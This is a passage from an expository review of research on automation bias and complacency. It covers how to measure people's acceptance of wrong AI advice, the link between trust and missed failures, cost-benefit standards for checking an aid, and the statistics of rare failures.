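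abandonment rate = correct first answers abandoned for wrong advice / correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this kind of count with 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's predictions in front of them. The researchers used a working AI system and did not plant any of its mistakes. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum a laboratory needs for one kind of DNA test.

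In 67 of the 560 assessments with the AI system, a specialist switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

That denominator includes every case in which the AI was right or the specialist's first answer was wrong, so nobody could have abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice. Among the remaining cases, in which the specialist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the abandonment rate is at least 7% and may be much higher. If there were 100 such cases, for example, the rate would be 38%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review. But a rate over all assessments also depends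 on how often the aid is wrong, so similar figures from different aids don't show that people were equally ready to follow wrong advice.

The 25% line makes the count rather coarse. A specialist who moves from 26% to 24% can count as having abandoned a correct answer, but one who moves from 90% to 30% cannot, because both estimates are above the line. Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown, and the specialists abandoned 19 correct answers in each half. But in those cases their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people don't always give the same estimate twice. A group that estimated the images twice without an aid would have shown how many such changes to expect.

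Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, avoided the two-week gap by showing the advice immediately after the first answer. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers counted automation bias only when the recommendation came from the AI, and only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

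The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The trial totals are close to the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so they appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues restricted the analysis to wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates roughly doubled, to 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still switched less often, but anyone comparing these results with another study would need to know which pair of figures to use.

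Kahn and colleagues don't mention further restricting the trials to those in which the first answer was correct. This could matter because the groups differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing between two answers would give. Someone who starts with a wrong answer can't abandon a correct one, so the public had fewer chances to make this error, and its true abandonment rate may be well above 18%. However, a person who has guessed correctly has little reason to defend the guess, and taking advice may be sensible. The difference between the groups could therefore come partly from the cadets' greater skill with aircraft. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the public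 in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people were more used to AI.

### Silent failures and missing first answers

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure omission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so there was no second answer to compare it with. A researcher could adapt the method by asking mammogram readers for a first opinion, showing them the image with no marks from the aid, and counting how many withdrew a correct suspicion of cancer. This would catch readers who treat the lack of marks as advice, but would miss those who normally skip unmarked areas because they expect the aid to mark anything important. Asking them for a first opinion would make them search the whole image.

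The same difficulty affects commission errors. In much ordinary work, the advice appears together with the case and the user never records an independent answer. When an AI agent does a whole task, there may be no first answer at all. Requiring one gives researchers something to compare with the final answer, but it also makes people do the work that a complacent user would leave to the aid. Skitka's students saw the recommendations without first giving their own answers, and they followed 65% of the wrong ones. The cadets and the public switched to the wrong answer far less often, but they had examined the aircraft and chosen an answer before they saw any advice. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the first answer helped. Still, the 8.3% is not an estimate of how often the same cadets would follow wrong advice that they saw before making up their minds.

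## Do people who miss failures trust the automation more?

A person who trusts an aid too much may stop checking it, but a missed failure doesn't show how much the person trusted the aid. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggested in 1993 that their participants' trust rose and fell as the aid succeeded and failed, and that this might explain some of the misses. They reported no measure of trust, so the suggestion remained untested. Several later researchers measured both trust and failure detection.

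### Experiments that measured both

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people. After each of the four half-hour sessions, participants rated their trust in the automated system on a ten-point scale. Six people had a system that was always 87.5% reliable, six had one that was always 56.25% reliable, and the other twelve had one that alternated between these levels.

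The people with the constant 87.5% aid caught the fewest failures, fewer even than those with the constant 56.25% aid, which had not happened in 1993. If they missed failures because they trusted the aid too much, they should have given it higher trust ratings than the other groups did, but the ratings did not differ significantly. However, each group had only six people, and Bagheri and Jamieson put the power of this test at only 0.3, so it would miss a real difference of the expected size about 70% of the time.

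Across all participants, those with higher trust ratings tended to have lower detection rates (r = −0.39) and to go longer between looks at the gauges (r = 0.34). Differences in trust account for about 15% of the variation in detection (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

The correlation of −0.39 is also less certain than it looks. With one data point for each of the 24 participants, it would fall just short of statistical significance and be compatible with anything from no link to a correlation of about −0.7. Bagheri and Jamieson report p < .01, so they must have used several data points from each participant, but four ratings from one person are less informative than one rating from each of four people.

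*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays for failures. In both, people with a more reliable aid trusted it more and monitored less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiments, reports that monitoring got worse as trust rose in both. People who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation also monitored worse overall.

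Differences in the aid's reliability could produce a correlation between trust and missed failures even if trust had no effect on how people monitored the aid. A more reliable aid gives people better reason to trust it and fewer failures to keep them alert, so its users would have higher trust and lower detection rates. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people who used the same aid for the same length of time.

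Lee and See's review of earlier research, *Trust in Automation* (2004), found no convincing evidence of a link between trust and monitoring, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Lee and See were more confident that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. But deciding to use an aid is different from deciding how often to check it. A pilot who has switched on an autopilot can still watch it closely or ignore it.

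### Complacency-potential questionnaires

Some researchers try to measure complacency potential, a lasting tendency to monitor automation too little, by asking people about automation in general instead of the particular aid they are using. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the best-known questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in 1993. Merritt and colleagues recount that the scale began as 100 statements, which four readers familiar with the idea of complacency cut to 16. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller."

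Singh and colleagues analysed answers from 139 people and sorted the statements into four groups, which they called confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and none of which is about checking. Scores on the scale correlated at −0.42 with detection of automation failures, so people who thought better of automation tended to catch fewer failures.

That result depended on a median split, in which researchers divide participants into high and low scorers at the middle score. Someone just above the middle then counts the same as the top scorer, but differently from someone who scored one point lower. In a small sample, a few people near the middle can change the result.

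MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. High scorers on the complacency scale monitored worse than low scorers, but they also did worse at tracking. If they had neglected the monitoring because they trusted the automated system, they should have had more attention for tracking and done better at it. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people got bored and at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday mental slips. The scale may partly measure a general difficulty in concentrating.

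Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements for a revised scale and tested them on 475 people online. They avoided naming specific technologies because the 1993 scale had mentioned video recorders and card catalogues. The statements formed two separate scales. Alleviating Workload covers using automation to reduce one's workload, and Monitoring covers keeping watch over the automation.

The researchers then asked respondents to imagine using various automated systems while busy and say how often they would monitor each one. They treated a low answer as hypothetical complacency. Only the Monitoring scale was significantly related to it, and the correlation was again −0.42. People who thought monitoring was important said they would do more of it. The scale improved the prediction even after Merritt and colleagues accounted for the other questionnaires, including one about the tendency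 to trust machines.

This −0.42 is much weaker evidence about missed failures than the 1993 figure, because the survey respondents had nothing to monitor. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs watching will naturally claim to watch an imaginary system. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against real behaviour with eye-tracking. Still, the Monitoring scale did not correlate with the 1993 scale, which mostly concerns trust. To predict how much people check, asking about checking is probably better than asking about trust.

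### Why the link may look weak

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of research methods, distinguishes the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. The two can fail to match simply because of how researchers measure them. For example, researchers may ask for a single rating at the end of a half-hour session, although trust may have changed several times during it.

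Ratings may also be too coarse to show differences between aids. Lee and See call it "poor resolution" when a large change in what automation can do produces only a small change in trust. They also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions. A participant who thinks the simulator works well might rate it eight out of ten despite doubts about the gauges.

Even a perfect measure of trust might not predict detection very well, because people have other reasons for watching or ignoring an aid. A busy person may distrust an aid and still have no time to check it. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the other influences on reliance. In *Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Institute of Technology thesis, older and younger adults trusted a decision aid about equally but differed in how much they relied on it. The author attributed this difference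 to perceived workload.

The small number of failures also makes a correlation with trust harder to detect. Suppose true detection rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and trust correlates with them at −0.6. If each person faces 24 failures, as people with the constant 87.5% aid did over two hours, chance variation in the scores reduces the expected correlation to −0.50. If each person faces only one failure, every score is either 0 or 100%, and the expected correlation falls to −0.18. Researchers would need about 240 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. A strong link between trust and checking could therefore look weak or go undetected in an experiment of the usual size.

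### How unnoticed failures affect trust

Missing failures may also lead people to trust an aid more. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a feedback model of complacency. A user who checks an aid a little less usually suffers no harm, because the aid is usually right. This encourages the user to check even less next time, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Experiencing a failure makes the user more careful again.

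We can infer from this model that a failure can't correct a user's trust unless the user notices it. A user who misses the failure sees only another period in which nothing went wrong, which may even make them more careless.

The size of the possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose again that 100 malfunctions occur, the aid deals with 88, and the user catches four of the other 12. The user has then seen 92 malfunctions, of which the aid dealt with 88, so the aid appears to be 96% reliable. In general, if R is the aid's true reliability and D is the user's detection rate:

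apparent reliability = R / [R + (1 − R)D]

A user who catches every failure sees the aid's true reliability, while one who catches none sees even a poor aid as perfect, as long as it handles some malfunctions. At a detection rate of 33%, the aid that is 56.25% reliable would appear about 80% reliable.

Researchers have also described the growth of trust mathematically. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a model by Gao and Lee in which trust moves gradually towards what the user believes the automation can do:

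T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + sB(n) + ε(n)

Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the user's belief about the automation's capability, and ε(n) is random variation. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows belief. Without random variation, if trust starts at 88, belief is 96 and s is 0.25, trust rises to 90 after one step and 91.5 after two, and eventually settles at 96. The true reliability of 88% affects trust only through the user's belief.

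People can suspect that an aid fails more often than they notice. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people whose aid was a constant 87.5% reliable had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference was not quite significant. They suggested that these people knew the aid was imperfect and suspected they were missing failures. In the Georgia Tech thesis, people also often judged an aid to be less reliable than it was. False alarms lowered their trust more than the aid's misses did, perhaps partly because false alarms are easier to notice.

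The −0.39 correlation is harder to interpret because missing failures may itself raise trust. Bagheri and Jamieson did not tell participants when they had missed a failure, so participants who missed many failures knew of only a few and had some reason to rate the aid highly at the end of the session. The correlation could therefore arise if trust caused the misses, the misses caused the trust, or each reinforced the other. It would help to check whether trust ratings from one session predict misses in the next, after allowing for how many failures each person had already missed.

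### Trust after failures that people notice

The failures were hard to overlook in a driving experiment by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*. Forty people sat in a simulator of an automated car driving along a motorway, and they could watch YouTube videos on a tablet during the drive. They wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers asked them eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system from one to seven.

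The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second, there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly several times, and the researchers told the drivers that half of their pay depended on how well the drive went. Average trust was 5.7 on the first drive and 3.8 on the second. On the second drive, the drivers also spent less time looking at the videos (27%, down from 42%) and took control more often (3.3 times, up from 1.3). Everyone did the drives in the same order, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that extra practice would normally have increased trust.

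On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, and the drivers immediately looked at the road more. Once the car was driving normally again, they soon went back to watching the road as much as they had before the swerve, while trust took longer to recover. The researchers could not tell whether trust and monitoring really recover at different speeds. But trust recovered fully, so even a failure that people notice may make them more careful only for a while.

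These averages show that trust and monitoring changed together when conditions changed, but not that drivers who trusted the car more monitored it less. Ebinger and colleagues cite three earlier driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two that did not.

Looking at the road and taking control are trusting behaviours as Kohn and colleagues use the term. Researchers usually count missed failures as behavioural measures too, because they are observed rather than reported. But a miss is a less direct measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues' model of trust separates behaviour from its outcome, and the outcome also depends on how accurate the system is. A driver who watches videos for 42% of a trip behaves the same way whether or not the car swerves, but can miss a failure only if one occurs. Time spent looking at the road is therefore a more direct measure of checking,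 although researchers still need a normative model, a stated standard of how much a good driver would look, to decide whether a driver looked too little.

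## When is a missed failure not a sign of complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure can't show on its own that a person was complacent, meaning that they checked too little. A person with several tasks can't watch all of them all the time. If a reliable aid is handling one task, it makes sense to check that task rarely and spend the time where it is more useful. Anyone who checks rarely will miss some failures, even if they divide their attention perfectly.

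Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to compare how often a person checks with how often an ideal monitor would. In Moray's terms, someone who checks less than the ideal is complacent, someone who checks more is sceptical, and someone who matches it is "eutactic". None of these definitions depends on missed failures, so a sceptical person can still miss one and a complacent person can catch them all by luck.

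### How an ideal monitor misses failures

In the 1993 gauge experiment, a shifted pointer stayed shifted for ten seconds unless the participant responded. Suppose someone glances at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognises a shifted pointer. A malfunction can begin at any moment, so there is a 10/30 chance that a glance falls within its ten seconds, and this person catches 33% of the aid's failures.

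A person who looked at the gauges steadily twice a minute could catch about a third of the malfunctions, which was the average detection rate of the people whose aid had constant reliability. Those people probably didn't look at such regular intervals, and one glance at a wobbling pointer may not be enough. To catch everything, a person would have to look every ten seconds, which would interrupt the joystick and fuel tasks three times as often. Whether the extra glances are worthwhile depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with a drifting joystick target, and the researchers' instructions didn't settle that.

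The results give some reason to doubt that these participants were ideal monitors, since the people with a variable aid caught far more failures without neglecting their other tasks. People also didn't do significantly better with the poor constant aid than with the good one, although the poor one gave them more reason to watch. Moray and Inagaki's objection means that the researchers needed a standard before they could say that anyone had checked too little, but it doesn't prove that the participants checked enough.

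### When a check is worth its cost

A simple standard compares what a check costs with what it can be expected to save. A check is worth making when:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the aid is wrong, s is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the time lost if the error gets through, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose a check takes one minute and reveals nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to fix. The table compares two aids over 1,000 cases each.

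| | Aid wrong once in 200 cases | Aid wrong once in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from one check | 0.225 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
| Best policy | Check nothing | Check everything |
| Automation failures | 5 | 50 |
| Failures missed on average | 5 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% |

Checking everything would take 1,000 minutes with either aid, but it would save about 225 minutes with the better one and 2,250 with the worse one. Two users who each follow the best policy miss the same number of failures, but the miss rate is 100% for the user with the better aid and 10% for the other. An evaluator who used the miss rate to measure complacency would wrongly conclude that the first user was extremely complacent.

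The break-even point is p = c / (s × L) = 1/45, so checking is worthwhile if the aid is wrong in more than about 2.2% of cases. Some types of case can exceed this rate even when the average is below it. Suppose the better aid handles 2,000 cases, including 100 of an unusual type, and gets five of the unusual cases and five of the others wrong. Its error rate is still 1 in 200 overall, but it is 1 in 20 for the unusual cases. The best policy is now to check those 100 and leave the other 1,900 unchecked. A user who does this catches 4.5 of the ten failures on average, and one who checks nothing is now checking too little.

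The formula also leaves out what users learn from checking. A user who never checks may have no way of learning that the aid has got worse and is now wrong once in 20 cases, so it makes sense to check now and then even when no single check is worth the effort on its own. Some faults also persist, so one check can prevent many errors. On the *Royal Majesty*, a single comparison with the Loran-C after the GPS had drifted could have prevented all the later errors.

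That ship also shows how much depends on L. Suppose that one GPS failure in a hundred, if missed at an hourly check, led to a grounding that cost $7 million, and that comparing the two receivers took a dollar's worth of an officer's time. With s at 0.9, the comparison would be worth making if the GPS failed more than about once in 63,000 checks. Three and a half years is only about 31,000 hours, so the officers' good experience with GPS could not have shown that it was reliable enough to leave unchecked. Moray and Inagaki's objection is much stronger for a busy person whose mistakes are easy to correct than for an officer whose main job is to know where the ship is.

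People seem to respond to reliability roughly as the formula suggests, though how precisely is unclear. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) note that some theorists consider it adaptive to check an aid less if it has been reliable. They gave 193 people 120 missions each, in which an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. The aid's information was accurate on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others. After each mission, participants learned whether the aid had been right, so they could estimate p fairly well. Those with the more reliable aid trusted it more and decided faster and more accurately, but the researchers also associate high reliability with accepting more of the wrong advice.

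Half of the participants had a display that also showed how the aid had calculated its scores, which should have made errors easier to find. With this display, people using the 65% reliable aid no longer rejected more correct advice than people using the 90% reliable aid. But it did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice from the more reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that these users may have been checking less. An explanation of the aid's reasoning can only help people who look at it, and people who think the aid is almost always right have less reason to look.

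### Standards that researchers have built

Bagheri and Jamieson, who measured both trust and looking when they repeated the gauge experiment, also tried to work out how often an ideal participant would look. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. They concluded that the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the aid's reliability. People whose aid had constant, high reliability had the pattern with the higher penalty, but it became more efficient with time. They argued that this improvement didn't fit the idea that complacency had caused the poor monitoring.

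Reliability made no difference to the ideal, even though the calculation above depends entirely on p. The two results are compatible if missing a malfunction is so much worse than having to glance that even the more reliable aid is worth watching closely. The ideal participant would then look just often enough to catch any ten-second malfunction, whichever aid they had.

The argument from improvement is less convincing. It counts against the idea that people grow steadily more careless as they get used to a reliable aid, but a person can be getting better and still meet the 2010 definition of complacency. Whether they meet it depends on why their pattern of checking the gauges hurt performance. Looking too rarely, too often or at the wrong moments can all hurt performance, but only looking too rarely is complacency.

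Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) set their standard differently. They used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, in which an aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The tank levels, flow readings and history graphs that could confirm a diagnosis stayed hidden until the user clicked on them. The computer logged which of these each person opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis. The researchers compared this log with a list of the readings a proper check required, and treated any shortfall as complacency.

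Comparing a person's checks with a list of required checks avoids the circularity that concerned Merritt and colleagues, because a person can skip checks while the aid is still working perfectly. Bahner and colleagues tested 24 people. About a fifth of them followed the aid's diagnosis when it was wrong, and they had generally checked less than the others. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who had not.

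A list of everything a complete check would involve doesn't show that a complete check is worth making. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a newer version of the simulation with 56 engineering students and made two lists of readings. The first contained all the relevant readings, which could help in checking a diagnosis, and the second contained only the necessary ones, without which the user couldn't be certain. Over the three 40-minute blocks with the aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but continued to open about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Judged by the first list, they were becoming more complacent, but Manzey and colleagues interpret the results as participants learning to check efficiently, which fits the second list.

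Participants apparently considered how much effort a check took, which even the shorter list does not reflect. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis took two readings to check and 93.1% when it took three or four. When they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, the figure fell to 91.1%. With the most automated aid, which would carry out the repair itself once the user agreed, people often opened the readings but skipped the adjustments.

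A rough calculation suggests that a fully rational participant might have checked much less. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. A wrong repair order meant controlling the system by hand for longer, because a repair took 60 seconds and the user then had to find the real fault. Suppose that this wasted 90 seconds, that a full check took 15 seconds, and that s was 0.9. A check would then have saved about four seconds on average, less than the time it took, and would have been worthwhile only if a wrong order wasted more than five minutes.

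Those numbers wouldn't suit a real space capsule, where a wrong repair might kill the crew. The researchers had also told participants to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. An employer might reasonably give the same instruction, since it bears losses that the operator doesn't. So "open every necessary reading" is a sensible standard if L is large or if checking is part of the job. Someone who falls short of it has disobeyed an instruction, which is easier to establish than that checking would have been worth their time.

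### People who didn't look

People can miss a failure for several reasons, and not looking is the one that best fits the ordinary idea of complacency. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found direct evidence of it in a 2005 simulation with experienced air traffic controllers. An aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were going to come too close together. When the aid failed to warn them of one such conflict, fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked by hand.

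Eye movements tell a researcher more about why a failure was missed than a count of misses does, but they don't establish how much looking is enough. Controllers are supposed to look at the radar less when they have an aid, because otherwise the aid would save them no effort. To call these controllers complacent, a researcher would have to know how much less they could have looked before the risk outweighed the benefit.

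Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Moray and Inagaki had the same situation in mind. People in it look away from the automated task because they have manual tasks to do, which is a good reason to.

### People who looked but didn't take it in

A person can also look straight at the evidence and fail to register it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not fix poor monitoring. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman laid the automated gauges on top of the joystick task, so that anyone following the target had the gauges in view. People still missed the aid's failures. The main problem was therefore not how far their eyes had to travel, and an eye-tracker might have shown them looking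 in the right place.

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 14 students diagnosed every fault themselves and 42 used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Training had therefore given the students the skill to recognise the fault, so its difficulty can't explain the gap of 36 percentage points between the groups.

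The obvious explanation is that the 18 had not checked, but 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. The readings plainly contradicted the aid, and those 11 accepted the diagnosis anyway. Only seven had made an incomplete check. (Manzey and colleagues had apparently presented the same experiment in 2008. Parasuraman and Manzey give the share who had checked everything as half.)

While the aid was right, people who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, the people who caught the error slowed down sharply, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues infer that those who missed it were still performing the checks but no longer paying attention.

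People slow down when they notice that something doesn't fit, so a simpler reading of the timing is that noticing the contradiction caused the extra seconds, rather than the other way around. If so, it is unclear whether the people who missed it had been any less attentive beforehand. Their earlier checks had looked much the same as everyone else's, and some of them may just have had an unlucky moment. With one wrong diagnosis per person, there is no way to tell a settled habit from a lapse.

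People might also have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was right. To test this, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the participant had opened, and how the important readings related to each other. If participants who had opened everything could describe the contradiction, they must have discounted it; if they couldn't, they had presumably looked without taking it in.

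In one stopped simulation of this kind, 11 people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had checked too little. Four had opened everything they needed but did not know that the readings contradicted the aid, which suggests inattention. Only one knew about the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

Eleven people are too few for the proportions to mean much. The method also relies on memory, though only over seconds. Airline pilots recalled signs of fire that had never appeared, but after a longer gap. Someone might have felt that a reading was odd, ignored it, and then been unable to say what was wrong. Still, stopping the simulation separates three causes that a count of missed failures lumps together. A log of clicks can separate only the first from the other two.

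Whether inattentive checking is complacency depends on what the standard requires. People who open all the required readings without taking them in meet a standard that only requires opening them, but not one that requires comparing them with the diagnosis. The second standard is closer to what anyone would want from a check, but a researcher can't tell from a log whether someone met it. The difference also matters in practice, because a rule that forces users to open every reading would help those who skipped some but not those who opened them all without taking them in.

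### People who couldn't tell, or didn't bother to correct it

Some people look carefully and still can't tell that the aid is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables with a suggested figure for each, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

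The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for instance because two digits were confused. They caught about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

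Nobody in the trial worked without suggestions, so there is no manual baseline for these errors. But one of the other tables shows that difficulty was a large part of the problem. Its suggested figure was right, though seeing why required knowing about two different ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. 79% of participants rejected the figure, even though blind trust in the AI system would have given them the right answer. People who misjudge a difficult table in this way will also miss real errors, and an evaluator who sees only the misses may mistake their confusion for trust in the AI system.

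Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. As the researchers expected, people who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. Some of them may have seen that a figure was wrong and accepted it to avoid having to correct it. A miss of this kind is a poor sign of how closely someone was looking, because they did notice the failure.

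However, the extra work did not make people less accurate overall. Those who had to supply a correction also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark errors. (The gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences.) In terms of signal detection theory, they seem to have become less willing to report errors, but no worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. If they had simply stopped looking at the tables, their accuracy should have fallen. The trial recorded only people's answers, not what they noticed, so some may still have looked less while others thought harder before objecting.

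If people were weighing effort against benefit precisely, they should also have worked harder when accuracy could earn them money. Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and this made no meaningful difference. But an average participant's chance of winning was worth only about seven pence, and Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best. The bonus also would not have taught anyone the accounting rules.

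Among the participants who had answered a questionnaire a week earlier, those with a more favorable view of AI let more wrong suggestions through and were less accurate. The questionnaire was about AI in general, so it has the same weakness as earlier researchers' trust questionnaires, but the result is a reason not to attribute every miss to skill or effort. Overtrust, difficulty and the effort of making corrections probably all contributed to the miss rate.

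An evaluator needs different evidence for each way of missing a failure. Clicks or eye movements can show that someone didn't look. To show that someone looked but didn't take in the information, the evaluator has to ask them what they saw, soon after they decide. Having people work through the same cases without the automation shows whether they have the skill to catch the error. To find out whether people notice errors but let them stand, the evaluator can make objecting as easy as agreeing and see whether the misses go down.

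### Is "complacency" just a way of blaming the operator?

Moray and Inagaki had a moral objection as well as a statistical one. Aerossurance quotes their view that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design." In the space-capsule simulation, for example, the designers had hidden the readings behind clicks and made some diagnoses far more laborious to check than others, and people checked the more laborious ones less. An investigator could attribute the resulting misses to the users' attitude or to the screen layout.

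In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly that complacency, like several other popular concepts in the field, is a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. They objected that such concepts only replace one big term with another and that nothing could prove them wrong. An operator who misses something is called complacent, and the miss is then used as proof of the complacency. They also objected that people apply these concepts far beyond the situations in which anyone has studied them.

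Railway accident reports use the word "complacency" broadly. Aerossurance describes a study by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of track workers who narrowly avoided being hit by trains. In the agency's records back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, cited in 75% of cases. In one near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, the whole team agreed that they had been complacent. They had walked along an open line earlier that day without trouble and assumed they could do it again after lunch.

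The workers in that case had taken one safe walk as evidence that the next would be safe, although a single walk is very weak evidence about a small risk of death. These details explain more than the word "complacency" does. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators stop using the word and ask instead whether the person saw the risk and, if so, why they accepted it. Someone who did not see the risk has underestimated p or L, while someone who saw and accepted it has judged both correctly and still decided that checking was not worth it. Better information might help the first person but is unlikely to change the second person's decision.

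Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the folk-model charge in 2008. They were defending trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), but their argument also applies to complacency. They held that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish each from performance. Researchers can then use a concept that is separate from performance to predict performance, and test whether those predictions are wrong.

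Complacency can be disproved as an explanation when researchers state a standard for checking and record checking directly. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had taken every necessary reading, so a failure to check did not explain most of these errors. Researchers who count missed failures and call the total complacency cannot make such a finding, and Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies in full to their studies.

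## How do rare failures distort the count?

Researchers can count missed failures only when an aid fails, and good aids seldom do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. The better constant aid in the 1993 gauge experiment failed twice every ten minutes, which is 120 million times as often. Failures as rare as the real system's would leave an experimenter with nothing to count, but making them frequent enough for a good count means testing people on an aid unlike the real one.

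This probably makes people look more watchful than they are at work. Bailey's participants monitored less well when an aid was more reliable, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems got even worse as they gained experience with them.

### How much can twelve failures show?

Suppose again that a user catches four of an aid's 12 failures. The best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, but the same user might catch six of the next 12, or two. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method, Wilson's, works well for small counts:

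interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96. With p = 4/12 and n = 12, the interval runs from about 14% to 61%, so this user may miss fewer than half of failures or as many as six out of seven.

A perfect score leaves a lot of doubt too. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 12 failures in a row is (1 − m)¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

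m = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

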